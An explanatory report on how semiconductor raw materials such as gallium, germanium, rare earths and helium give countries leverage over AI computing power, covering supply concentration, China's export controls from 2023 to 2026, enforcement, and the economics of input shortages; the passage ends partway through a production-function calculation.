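# Semiconductor Raw Materials as Leverage over AI Computing Power

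## Which raw materials an AI computer depends on

Semiconductor raw materials are the metals, minerals and gases that go into computer chips, or that factories use up in making them. For several of these materials, one country supplies most of the world, and governments have begun to exploit that position. Since August 2023, China has required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics and optics, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States. Analysts disagree about whether such restrictions can change how much AI computing power another country gets, and how long any effect would last.

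Computing power, usually called compute, is the capacity to train and run AI models, together with the hardware that supplies it. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring who gets access to compute. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's survey of the industry's supply chain, cites the reasons Girish Sastry and colleagues gave in 2024 for thinking this feasible: compute is detectable, excludable (a supplier can refuse a buyer) and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated. Gallium fully shares only the concentrated supply chain. It can end up in a phone, a radar set or an LED as easily as in a data centre, and the seller may never learn which.

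Leverage is the ability to change another party's computing power or conduct by withholding an input or threatening to. A threat can change conduct without reducing the supply of chips, so evidence for one kind of leverage is not evidence for the other. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one firm or country dominates and that buyers cannot quickly bypass. A country that supplies nearly all of a metal does not control a chokepoint if buyers could get the metal elsewhere within weeks.

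### From quartz to the finished server

An AI server holds several accelerators (chips designed for AI workloads, such as graphics processing units, or GPUs), along with memory, network links and power supplies. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) estimates the materials consumed by the ten training runs for a family of Portuguese language models, based on how much of a GPU's three-year life each run used. The total included 307 grams of copper (mostly from heat sinks), 10 grams of iron, 4.5 of tin, 3 of silicon and 2.5 of nickel. The materials that governments have restricted are present in far smaller amounts, or are used only in manufacturing, so weight is a poor guide to which materials matter. Data on AI-specific hardware are so scarce that *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, relied on the composition of standard rack servers instead.

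The silicon in a chip starts as quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust. Smelters heat it with carbon in electric furnaces to get silicon metal, which is about 99% pure. China made 87% of the world's silicon metal in 2025, according to Akimitsu's figures, though chips use only a small fraction of it. Chemical plants then convert the metal into a compound, distil it, and recover silicon in which perhaps one atom in a billion is an impurity. Wafer makers melt this silicon, pull a single large crystal from the melt and slice it into discs.

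The melt sits in a crucible of fused high-purity quartz, which is much rarer than the quartz that went into the smelter. In *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a chapter of the annual commodity report of the US Geological Survey (USGS), Goodin (2026) defines high-purity quartz as natural quartz with less than 100 parts per million of impurities. None of the crucible ends up in the chip except a little oxygen that dissolves into the crystal, so the crucible is a process material, one that chipmakers use up or wear out during production.

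The fab, the factory that makes chips on the wafers, uses many more raw materials. Helium carries heat away from the back of a wafer while plasma etches the front. Neon fills the lasers of older lithography machines, which still print many layers of an advanced chip. Yttrium oxide coatings protect the walls of etching chambers from the plasma, and motors with rare-earth magnets move wafers into position. Processing an advanced wafer takes about three months.

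Fewer materials stay on the wafer. Copper forms most of the wiring, tungsten fills the tiny contacts between the wiring and the transistors, and a hafnium compound insulates the transistor gates. Some germanium also stays, alloyed with silicon beside the transistor channels. It arrives as germane gas, which *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) lists among the metal's semiconductor uses.

An AI computer uses gallium in its power supply and in some lasers, but not in the processor, whose logic is silicon. FP Analytics (2025), the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, overstates gallium's role when it names it among the elements behind the chips "at the heart of every GPU". A gallium shortage would therefore affect AI through the equipment around the processor.

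High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and consists of stacked memory chips, which are made in similar fabs and need much the same materials. Advanced packaging uses tin-based solder to join the processor and memory on a base with very fine copper wiring. The finished accelerator goes onto a circuit board, for which the USGS lists copper, tin, silver, gold, tantalum, palladium and platinum. The amounts can be tiny. For example, a standard rack server contains about 0.3 grams of tantalum, in its capacitors.

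An accelerator needs power at a low voltage and a very high current, and every conversion along the way loses some as heat. Gallium nitride converters switch faster than silicon ones and lose less power, though silicon can do the same job. The International Energy Agency (IEA) gave power converters as its example of gallium in data centres, according to Axios' *AI development's other challenge besides power* (2025), and Argus Media, a commodity-price service, reports increasing use of gallium nitride in AI facilities.

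Links between servers are harder to make without the restricted metals. At the speeds AI clusters need, copper cables carry a signal only a few metres, so longer links need a transceiver to turn it into light. Silicon emits light very poorly, so the lasers are made from compound semiconductors, with gallium arsenide used for some short links and indium phosphide for longer ones. Manufacturers build these lasers on a substrate, a crystalline wafer usually made of the same compound. In *Indium*, Crangle (2026) lists indium phosphide laser diodes and high-speed photodetectors for optical communications, and expects AI to raise demand for the material. The light then travels through glass fibre whose core contains germanium dioxide, which keeps the light from leaking out by bending it slightly more than plain glass does. Tolcin found that fibre optics is the largest use of germanium in the United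 States.

Who feels a shortage first depends on where in this chain the material is used. A cut in helium or yttrium supplies affects fabs first. Most leading-edge fabs are in Taiwan, so a state that used such a cut to slow American AI would also harm the Taiwanese fabs and all their other customers. A cut in indium phosphide supplies affects makers of optical components first, while the fabs keep running.

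### By-products and purity grades

Several of these metals have no mines of their own. Gallium is a by-product metal, one that producers recover while refining another. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains on average 50 parts per million of gallium, or 50 grams per tonne, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Refiners can extract the gallium while they turn bauxite into alumina, from which smelters make aluminium. Indium comes mostly from zinc ore, which contains from under 1 to 100 parts per million of it, and germanium comes from zinc ore and some coals. Helium comes mainly from natural gas. The rare earths occur mixed together, so a mine cannot produce dysprosium without also producing a good deal of cerium.

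Gallium and germanium are by-products, so their output depends on production of the primary commodity and responds little to their own markets, as the IEA explains. Schnebele estimates that American imports of gallium metal in 2025 were worth about $15 million, which is too little for any alumina company to mine more bauxite. A higher gallium price can still persuade a refinery to install equipment that recovers gallium from the bauxite it already processes. Most Western refineries have never done so, and the lack of this equipment now limits gallium supply more than the amount of ore does.

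Gallium needs further purification before it is made into gallium arsenide wafers. Production statistics count low-purity gallium, which the USGS's *Gallium* (2025) defines as 99.99% pure. That leaves about a hundred foreign atoms per million. Engineers set the electrical behaviour of a laser or transistor by adding chosen impurities, often between a fraction of an atom and a few tens of atoms per million, and a hundred unplanned ones would overwhelm their effect. Wafer makers therefore want gallium that is 99.9999% or 99.99999% pure, with one foreign atom per million or per ten million. Specialist refiners reach this purity by repeatedly melting and recrystallising the metal.

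That second refining takes place in more countries than the first, so import figures don't always show where the gallium was first produced. From 2021 to 2024 the United States bought 28% of its gallium metal from Canada, 22% from Japan, 18% from China and 16% from Germany. But Canada and Germany produced no primary gallium in those years, so what they sold must have come from scrap, old stocks or primary metal made elsewhere, in practice mostly in China. The United States therefore depends on China for more than the 18% it buys directly. Even a country with its own refinery relies on one or two specialised suppliers for ultra-high-purity refining equipment, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 *Global Critical Minerals Outlook*.

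### Who supplies each material

The country shares quoted for these materials vary in quality. The USGS publishes output by country for gallium, indium, tungsten and helium, so anyone can check those shares. *Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026) reports that China mined 67,000 of the world's 85,000 tonnes in 2025. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026) reports that the United States produced 81 million cubic metres of helium and Qatar 63 million, out of a world total of 190 million.

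Germanium production is less clear because most producers do not report their output, and Tolcin gives no world total. For yttrium, Johnston's *Yttrium* (2026) estimates world mine production at 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes and says only that China produced most of it. Goodin ranks the United States first for high-purity quartz but gives no world figures. Sources such as *Semiconductor's Reliance on North Carolina* (2026), a newsletter from the investment firm Konvoy, claim that 70 to 90% of high-purity quartz comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, but no official statistic supports this.

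China's share of rare-earth production is larger in refining and magnet-making than in mining. China mined 270,000 tonnes in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*, or 69% of the world total of 390,000 tonnes reported in the USGS's *Mineral commodity summaries 2026* (2026). It does more than 90% of the world's refining and makes about 94% of rare-earth magnets.

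| Material | Use in AI hardware | Stays in the product? | Leading supplier and share | Source and year of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power converters; lasers for some short links | Yes | China, 99% of primary low-purity metal | Schnebele, 2025 |
| Germanium | Core of optical fibre; silicon-germanium in transistors | Yes | China; no official share | Tolcin, 2025 |
| Indium | Indium phosphide lasers and detectors; some solders | Yes | China, about 70% of refined metal | Crangle, 2025 |
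| Yttrium | Protective coatings in etching chambers | No | China, "most"; no exact share | Johnston, 2025 |
| Other rare earths | Magnets in fab machinery and disk drives; erbium in long-distance fibre links | Partly | China, 69% of mining and over 90% of refining | Congressional Research Service and USGS, 2025 (mining); IEA, 2026 outlook (refining) |
| Tungsten | Contacts between transistors and wiring | Yes | China, 79% of mining | Saloum, 2025 |
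| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for growing silicon crystals | No | United States; no official share | Goodin, 2025 |
| Helium | Cooling wafers in fabs; making optical fibre | No | United States, 43%; Qatar, 33% | Goodin, 2025 |

AI accounts for a small share of demand for most of these materials. About 60% of American tungsten goes into cutting and wear-resistant parts, and most of the world's indium goes into transparent coatings for flat screens. Semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres together account for 17% of American helium use. This makes it harder for a state to target AI in particular. Its restrictions would also affect makers of drill bits and televisions, and firms building AI data centres can usually outbid those makers when supplies run short.

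### How concentrated the supply is

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A market with one supplier scores 10,000 (100²), and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it. US competition authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

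In 2025 China made 99.0% of primary gallium, Russia 0.7% and Japan 0.3%, so the sum is

99.0² + 0.7² + 0.3² = 9,801 + 0.49 + 0.09 ≈ 9,802.

Akimitsu calculates 9,804 from unrounded shares, which is equivalent to a market with 1.02 equal-sized suppliers. The same calculation using USGS country figures gives about 5,100 for refined indium and 3,100 for helium.

Akimitsu wanted to compare such figures with those for the rest of the AI industry as of July 2026. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Advanced packaging, where the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC holds about 90%, scores 8,100. The machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip features score 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. He concludes that concentration rises as one moves from AI services toward raw inputs, where competition law cannot reach.

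The mineral scores are not directly comparable with most of the others, because they are based on countries' shares and most of the others on firms' shares. Akimitsu's data on AI developers give an index of around 490 by company and about 5,539 by country. High-bandwidth memory has three suppliers, the Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron. Shares of roughly 57, 22 and 21% reproduce his score of 4,174, and combining the two Korean firms raises it to about 6,700. China has several gallium producers, so a count by firm would put gallium well below 9,804.

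For export restrictions, concentration is best measured by country, because one licensing office can bind every producer in its jurisdiction. Gallium is still an extreme case by this measure, but packaging and lithography are about as concentrated, and China doesn't lead in either. Taiwan dominates packaging and the Netherlands dominates lithography.

The index is based on output, so a high score also leaves out stocks, substitutes and idle plants, which help decide whether a material is a chokepoint. Schnebele puts gallium capacity outside China at around 120,000 kilograms a year, against actual output there of 9,000. Much of that capacity is in countries such as Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan, which stopped producing between 2013 and 2016. Those plants may not be able to restart quickly.

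### Higher cost, delay and lost output

A restriction can raise the buyer's costs, delay its hardware or reduce how much it ever gets. Stratfor's *China, U.S.: Chinese Export Controls Still Causing Yttrium, Scandium Shortages* (2026) relayed a Reuters report of growing shortages at some semiconductor companies. The word "shortage" alone could mean any of these outcomes.

Even a steep rise in the price of gallium or germanium adds very little to the price of compute. If a product keeps using the same amount of each input, the percentage rise in its cost equals the percentage rise in the input's price times the input's share of the cost. Suppose gallium made up one ten-thousandth of the cost of a server. If its price rose fivefold, or 400%, the server would cost 0.04% more. Akimitsu calls gallium's real share of a chip's cost negligible without giving a number, but even a share ten times larger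 than this guess would add only 0.4%. The World Economic Forum (2025) reported price jumps of 25 to 30% for gallium and germanium after the restrictions of 2023 and 2024, and by the IEA's 2026 outlook gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Increases of that size can still ruin a small wafer maker.

Akimitsu infers that the danger lies in losing the material altogether rather than paying more for it, and the arithmetic supports this. Between those two outcomes, though, there is a wide range of possible delays. A licence may take months to arrive while the buyer runs down its stock. If the stock lasts, no chip is late. If it runs out, the outcome depends on spare capacity. A factory that loses one month's production and can then run 5% above its normal rate needs twenty months to catch up, while one that was already running at full capacity never recovers the lost output.

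*Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the growth of AI video, cites estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. If a material shortage cut logic production by a tenth, AI firms could in principle outbid phone and computer makers for the remaining chips and lose nothing. The same cut in packaging or memory would fall almost entirely on AI, because other buyers use so little of either. AI firms are likely to have less spare logic supply to draw on as their chips move to newer manufacturing processes.

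A mineral restriction has cut output in another industry. The IEA reports that some carmakers slowed or temporarily halted their plants after China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025. They cut production because they could not get the parts, not because of the price of rare earths, which account for less than 1% of a car's value. Tripling that price would add 0.1% to the car's cost.

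## How export controls on these materials work

Chinese producers could still export the rare earths that those carmakers needed, but each sale now had to wait for an export licence, a government's case-by-case permission to ship a controlled good. Licensing is the mildest of the five instruments China uses on these materials.

The State Council, China's cabinet, set the legal basis for all five in its *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which took effect on 1 December 2024. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers the regulation, which covers dual-use items, meaning goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses.

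### Five ways to restrict a material

The ministry can require export licences for a material by adding it to a control list. It can also impose temporary controls for up to two years and extend them twice. Either way, the requirement covers buyers in every country, and officials can approve one customer and refuse another without changing any rule. Licensing also gives the ministry information, because exporters have to name the end user and submit documents certifying the end use.

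A country ban is much blunter. With the State Council's approval, the ministry can prohibit exports of an item to a whole country under Article 13. China had rarely done so before December 2024, when it banned gallium and germanium sales to the United States. Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024), a law firm's summary written shortly before the regulation took effect, mentions lists of banned items only for North Korea. Under the December ban, officials will not permit gallium and germanium exports to the United States "in principle", which leaves them room for exceptions.

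The same December 2024 notice also bans exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. This ban is harder to apply to a firm with both military and civilian customers. For instance, a maker of gallium arsenide wafers may sell to both radar builders and suppliers of data-centre lasers. To keep buying Chinese gallium, it would have to persuade its supplier and the ministry that none of that gallium goes into radar.

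MOFCOM also keeps two lists of foreign organisations, a control list and a watch list. Chinese exporters may not sell dual-use items to anyone on the control list unless the ministry grants an exception. The watch list is for buyers whose end use the ministry could not verify. They can still buy, but every sale needs its own licence and a risk assessment, and the ministry has no deadline for deciding. On 24 February 2026 MOFCOM (2026) put 20 Japanese organisations on each list. The magnet maker TDK is on the watch list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control concern list including 20 Japanese entities* (2026).

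The fifth instrument covers goods outside China. Under Article 49, the ministry may require a licence when someone abroad transfers a Chinese material, a foreign product containing one, or a foreign product made with Chinese technology. No one needs such a licence until the ministry issues a further notice. It issued one for rare earths in October 2025, as the law firm CMS explains in *China tightens export controls on rare earths*.

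### A shipment through the licence office

If a Chinese refiner agrees to sell gallium to a wafer maker in Germany, only the refiner can apply for the licence, even though any delay would hurt the German firm, according to *Understanding China's Export Control Law* from Canada's Trade Commissioner Service. The refiner sends the ministry the contract, a technical description of the metal, proof of its managers' identity, and documents certifying the end user and end use. Officials may also ask for a certificate from the German government or any other material they consider necessary, and the regulation sets no limit on these requests.

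The ministry then has 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide. The count starts when it accepts the application, not when the refiner sends it, so a request for another document can delay the start. The count also excludes time spent on technical identification of the goods, expert opinions, and visits to the exporter or end user. If a sale would significantly affect national security, the ministry must refer it to the State Council, and sometimes also to the Central Military Commission, and the deadline no longer applies. The Canadian service warns that decisions often take longer than the published times.

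A single-item licence covers one shipment to one user and lasts at most a year. If a wafer maker wants monthly deliveries, its supplier needs twelve licences a year, and about two applications will be pending at any moment even if the ministry meets every deadline. A general licence would solve this, since it covers repeated shipments for up to three years. Only exporters with a working compliance system, a record of exporting the item and fairly stable customers can get one. Exporters can't use a general licence to supply firms on the watch list, which may be the worst consequence of listing for a firm that buys regularly.

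If the end user or end use changes after approval but before the metal ships, the refiner must return the licence and apply again. Customs officers check the licence at the border. They can also stop goods that the exporter thought needed no licence, and hold them while the ministry decides whether the control list covers them.

Officials can hold up a shipment for months without refusing an export licence. A slow approval may result from a policy decision, an overworked office or a badly prepared application, and the buyer usually can't tell which. This ambiguity helps a government that wants to tighten supply without announcing it. It is less useful for coercion, because a buyer needs to know what the government wants in order to comply.

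### The controls from 2023 to 2026

China announced export licence requirements for gallium and germanium in July 2023, nine months after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips. *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the requirements as retaliation. They covered exports to every country, as did later requirements for graphite and antimony. The December 2024 ban came within days of another round of American chip controls and was the first Chinese mineral restriction aimed at the United States alone. It changed little at first, since CSIS found no direct shipments of gallium or germanium metal from China to the United States in the preceding year.

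In 2025 the ministry extended the licence requirement to more materials. On 4 February it added certain tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products, including indium phosphide. On 4 April it added metals, oxides, alloys and magnets containing any of seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The law firm Pillsbury notes an exemption for electronic components and products made by further processing the magnets. A finished disk drive should therefore not need a licence to leave China, though its magnet would need one if exported separately.

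The October 2025 package added controls on five more rare earths, including erbium, and on equipment and technology for processing rare earths. The controlled forms of these elements include optical-fibre materials, and erbium-doped fibre amplifies signals on long-distance links between data centres. The package also contained the rules on goods made abroad.

In 2026 most new measures named buyers instead of materials. A notice of 6 January restricted dual-use exports to Japanese military users and to anyone else who might strengthen Japan's military, according to export-control lawyers Jiang and Xiong (2026). The February lists followed, and on 29 June MOFCOM (2026) added another 20 Japanese organisations to each. On 24 July MOFCOM (2026) listed 14 organisations from the European Union after the EU sanctioned Chinese companies over Russia.

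China put the ten American firms on its control list on 22 June (China Daily, 2026). Eight work mainly in defence. The other two are MP Materials, which runs the only operating rare-earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth, which is building a magnet factory. None is a chip designer, cloud company or AI developer. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* forecasts little effect on China's own magnet exports, but higher costs and delays for the two rare-earth companies, which will lose Chinese processing chemicals and technical help. If that is right, the listing will do less to disrupt today's AI hardware than to delay the point at which American buyers can do without Chinese rare earths.

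China has suspended two groups of export controls under a trade truce with Washington. It suspended the October 2025 package for a year in November 2025, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended separately, with the new period running from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on exports to American military users remains in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

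| Date | Control | Target | Status on 6 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | All countries | In force | CSIS |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to military users or for military purposes | United States | In force | Global Times |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban in principle on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 | People's Daily Online |
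| 4 February 2025 | Licences for indium, tungsten, tellurium, bismuth and molybdenum products | All countries | In force | Pillsbury |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | All countries | In force | Pillsbury |
| 9 October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, equipment and technology; rules on goods made abroad | All countries | Suspended to 10 January 2027 | AsiaOne |
| 6 January 2026 | Restrictions on military users and purposes | Japan | Open-ended when issued | Jiang and Xiong |
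| 24 February and 29 June 2026 | 40 organisations on the control list, 40 on the watch list | Japan | Open-ended when issued | MOFCOM |
| 22 June 2026 | Ten firms on the control list | United States | Open-ended when issued | China Daily |
| 24 July 2026 | 14 organisations on the control list | European Union | Open-ended when issued | MOFCOM |

The suspensions leave China's licensing system in place. While the ban is on hold, American buyers of gallium and germanium are again subject to the same licensing as other buyers. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a Global Rift newsletter briefing, stresses that the April 2025 licensing requirement for the seven rare earths still applies. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told S&P Global (2026) in May that the wording of a White House factsheet suggested China would keep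 its licensing system.

The latest pause on the ban, which ends on 27 January, is also shorter than the licence procedure. A Chinese supplier that applied on 30 November, the first working day of the extension, might not get an answer until about the end of January, even if the ministry accepted the application that day and met its deadline. Suppliers that applied earlier are better placed, but an American firm can't safely plan a year's purchases around a pause that may end before its first new licence arrives.

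### The October 2025 rules on chips and AI

The part of the October package that applied to trade between other countries is MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export three kinds of goods to another foreign country:

- listed rare-earth items that originally came from China;
- listed items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets;
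- foreign-made magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets (the discs from which factories deposit thin films), if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value.

The threshold applies to the value of the listed Chinese rare earths in an item divided by the value of the item. Suppose a Japanese magnet sells for $10 and contains 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The ratio is 2%, twenty times the 0.1% threshold, so the Japanese maker would need China's permission to send the magnet to a toolmaker in the Netherlands. If the same magnet goes into a $1,000 motor, the ratio falls to 0.02% and the motor doesn't need permission. An accelerator selling for $30,000 would reach the threshold only if it contained $30 worth of the listed rare earths, far more than any processor plausibly does.

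The 0.1% threshold catches materials and simple components much more readily than expensive machines. The rule is narrowed further because only certain materials count towards the threshold. Neodymium, the main rare earth in most strong magnets, doesn't count. Neither does yttrium oxide, which protects the walls of etching chambers, although yttrium metal does. The oxide still needs a licence to leave China under the April rule.

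Chips are not on the list of foreign-made goods either. But the notice also includes a model declaration for sellers to pass to their customers, and its wording is broader. It extends the licence requirement to any independently usable product built from a controlled item if Chinese rare earths make up more than 0.1% of the product's value. A toolmaker who read both texts could reasonably have been unsure which of its machines needed a licence.

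AI comes into the notice through the buyer's purpose. Officials would in principle refuse applications involving foreign military users, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or military purposes. They would decide case by case on goods for developing or producing any of the following:

- logic chips at 14 nanometres or smaller;
- memory chips with 256 or more layers;
- equipment and materials for making or testing those chips;
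- AI "with potential military uses", where only research and development counts.

This is the closest a material control has come to naming AI compute. The logic clause covers every leading accelerator, because they all use manufacturing generations newer than "14 nanometres", which dates from the mid-2010s. The memory clause fits AI less well. Its 256-layer test covers flash memory, which is used for storage, but not high-bandwidth memory, which limits accelerator production and stacks far fewer chips. The AI clause could be very wide, since a general-purpose model that writes software or analyses images has potential military uses whether or not its developer sells to an army.

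It is unclear what "case by case" would have meant in practice. Officials already examine each single-item application separately, and JETRO (2026), Japan's trade-promotion agency, asks how this review would differ from the ordinary one. Unlike the military clause, this clause carries no presumption of refusal. Its main effect may have been to make applicants disclose that a magnet was going into a machine for advanced chips, which would have let officials slow those shipments in particular. The clause also sets no limit on how much computing power a buyer may acquire.

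JETRO likens the rule on Chinese technology to the US foreign direct product rule, which Washington has used to stop foreign companies from selling chips and tools made with American technology to China. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls the chip and AI criteria almost identical to those in US controls. That is true for logic chips, but the flash memory thresholds differ, with the US threshold set at 128 layers.

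The 0.1% threshold has never taken effect. The ministry had planned to apply it from 1 December 2025, together with the rule on Chinese technology, but suspended both on 7 November. Only the rule on re-exporting Chinese-origin items took effect, for about four weeks. There is therefore almost no experience of how officials would treat an application from an advanced chip factory.

If the pause ends in January 2027, the effects could be harsher than in 2025, because the ministry has listed many more firms since. Under Notice 61, officials would in principle refuse foreign exporters' applications to supply any firm on the control list or the watch list, or any subsidiary at least 50% owned by a listed firm. TDK can now receive Chinese rare earths under licence from a supplier in China, but if the pause ended, a supplier in a third country would face a presumption of refusal when applying to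 send it items covered by the notice.

### Enforcement outside China

China can enforce a licence requirement fairly easily at its border, where customs officers can hold the goods, but it needs staff abroad to check what happens to them afterwards. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, reports in *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* that China has so far made limited use of its rules on end users and third countries, partly because the ministry lacks qualified staff overseas. Rhodium adds that Beijing is working to fix this, so the weakness may be temporary.

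Notice 61 would have relied mostly on paperwork. Each seller would have given the buyer a declaration stating what share of the item's value came from controlled Chinese rare earths, and the buyer would have passed on a new declaration with whatever it made from the item. Inspections could not easily replace these declarations, because once a factory has melted dysprosium from two countries into one batch of alloy, nobody can tell which of the dysprosium in a given magnet is Chinese. A false declaration would probably have been discovered only through an audit, a leak or a mismatch in trade records.

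The ministry can pressure companies that want to keep buying. If an importer refuses to cooperate with a check, officials can put it on the watch list, and they then have no deadline for deciding on its next shipment. This threat should work best on large firms that need Chinese materials every month, since a small trader can close and reopen under another name. The makers of advanced chips and chipmaking tools are few, large and easy to identify, so rules aimed at them might be harder to evade than a general ban on a metal that thousands of firms handle.

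Bans on a single country are easier to evade by rerouting goods through other countries. Under the December 2024 notice, people in any country are liable if they violate it by passing Chinese-origin goods to American buyers, a provision that now matters mainly for military customers. Before the ban, Canadian and German firms could legally sell Chinese gallium to the United States. Under the full ban, a Canadian refiner purifying Chinese gallium for an American customer would risk punishment in China, but the ministry would first have to learn of the sale and prove where the metal came from. Purification makes the origin harder to prove because it removes most of the trace impurities that might identify it.

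Rerouting could explain a recent pattern in China's rare earth trade. In June 2026 China's exports of rare earths and related products to the United States fell by 49% from a year earlier, to 1,700 tonnes, and those to Japan fell by 43.8%, to 1,600 tonnes. Exports to the Netherlands rose by 121.4%, to 1,400 tonnes, according to China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026). But the Netherlands has Europe's largest port, so the cargo may have gone to European factories. The totals also include products that need no licence.

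The percentages imply that the United States and Japan together received about 2,900 tonnes less than in June 2025, while the Netherlands received about 770 tonnes more. Even if all of the extra Dutch imports had gone on to American or Japanese buyers, they would have replaced only about a quarter of what those two countries lost.

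## The case that withholding a material could stop AI hardware production

Some analysts think a state could stop another country's AI hardware production by withholding a cheap metal that the hardware requires. The political part of their case is about why trade gives some states power over others, and the economic part is about why losing an input worth very little can be so costly. The economic part is strongest if the state can cut off nearly all of the supply, so it depends heavily on how much of the metal still gets through via third countries.

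### Trade dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman made the political argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade can create dependence and even domination, because every state can interrupt trade at its own borders (Liu and Yang, *International Power*, 2025). A dominant state can arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself. Hirschman called this the influence effect, according to the economist Barry Eichengreen (2026).

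Gallium fits this description unusually well. China's net exports in 2022 contained 159 tonnes of it, according to the USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024). That gallium was worth about $64 million at the price American importers paid for the metal, or $400 million at the price they paid for gallium in finished wafers. Both sums are very small relative to China's economy. The USGS estimates that losing these exports for a year would cost the American economy $3.1 billion.

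Liu and Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that they found China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. They also found that countries build up this kind of power when relations worsen. These results concern countries' overall trading power, so they don't show whether any one metal gives China power over AI.

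*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) shifted attention from pairs of trading partners to networks. Many global networks, such as the one banks use to send payment messages, have come to depend on a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny others access (the chokepoint effect) or collect information from what passes through (the panopticon effect), but it also needs suitable domestic institutions. The United States, for instance, could gather information from the internet but had no institutions for cutting other states off from it. China now meets both conditions for gallium, since the refineries are on its territory and its licensing system lets officials block a sale and learn who the end user is.

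The theory still fits a metal less well than a payments network. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Gallium has one dominant supplier but no such infrastructure. A bank that leaves the main messaging system loses its connection to other banks, so it can't easily leave unless they do too. A wafer maker can switch to non-Chinese gallium regardless of what other buyers do, provided somebody produces enough. China's power over gallium buyers therefore comes from the shortage of other producers, which is closer to what Hirschman had in mind.

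### Why a missing input matters more than an expensive one

The economic part of the case starts from the cost-share rule already applied to servers, which Akimitsu takes from standard economic theory. Let *C* be the cost of making one unit of a product, *p* the price of an input, and *x* the amount of that input in each unit. If the manufacturer already uses the cheapest mix of inputs, a small rise in *p* raises the unit cost by *x* for every extra dollar, so d*C*/d*p* = *x*. Multiplying both sides by *p*/*C* gives

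(d*C*/*C*) ÷ (d*p*/*p*) = *px*/*C*

The left side is the elasticity of unit cost with respect to the input's price, meaning the percentage change in unit cost for each 1% change in that price. The right side is the input's share of unit cost.

The USGS study contains enough data to estimate this share for gallium. American chipmakers used about 94 tonnes in 2022, mostly in imported gallium arsenide wafers, and the USGS values it at $194 million. The industry's shipments were worth $58.7 billion in 2021, so gallium accounted for about 0.3% of their value. For devices that contain gallium, which the USGS takes to be 7% of the total, the share is 4.7%. Most of that is the cost of making the wafers. The raw metal accounts for only about 0.9% of a gallium device's value, so doubling the metal's price would make the device about 0.9% more expensive. The effect on a whole server would be much smaller.

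Being able to afford gallium doesn't help a manufacturer that cannot get any. Akimitsu cites Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), who found that firms suffered large losses when natural disasters hit their suppliers, and that these losses were concentrated where the input was specific and hard to replace.

### Partial and near-total cuts

How much output a shortage costs depends on the elasticity of substitution, *s*, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with others. If *s* is zero, they cannot replace it at all. A constant-elasticity production function gives output as a fraction of its normal level:

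*Y*/*Y*₀ = [(1 − *a*) + *a·m*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*s*

Here *a* is the input's normal share of cost and *m* is the fraction of the input still available. Producers have their usual amounts of everything else. Suppose the input makes up a thousandth of the cost (*a* = 0.001) and is hard to replace (*s* = 0.1), so that *r* = −9. If a restriction removes 30% of the supply, *m* is 0.7, and 0.7⁻⁹ is about 24.8:

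*Y*/*Y*₀ = (0.999 + 0.001 × 24.8)^(−1/9) ≈ 0.997

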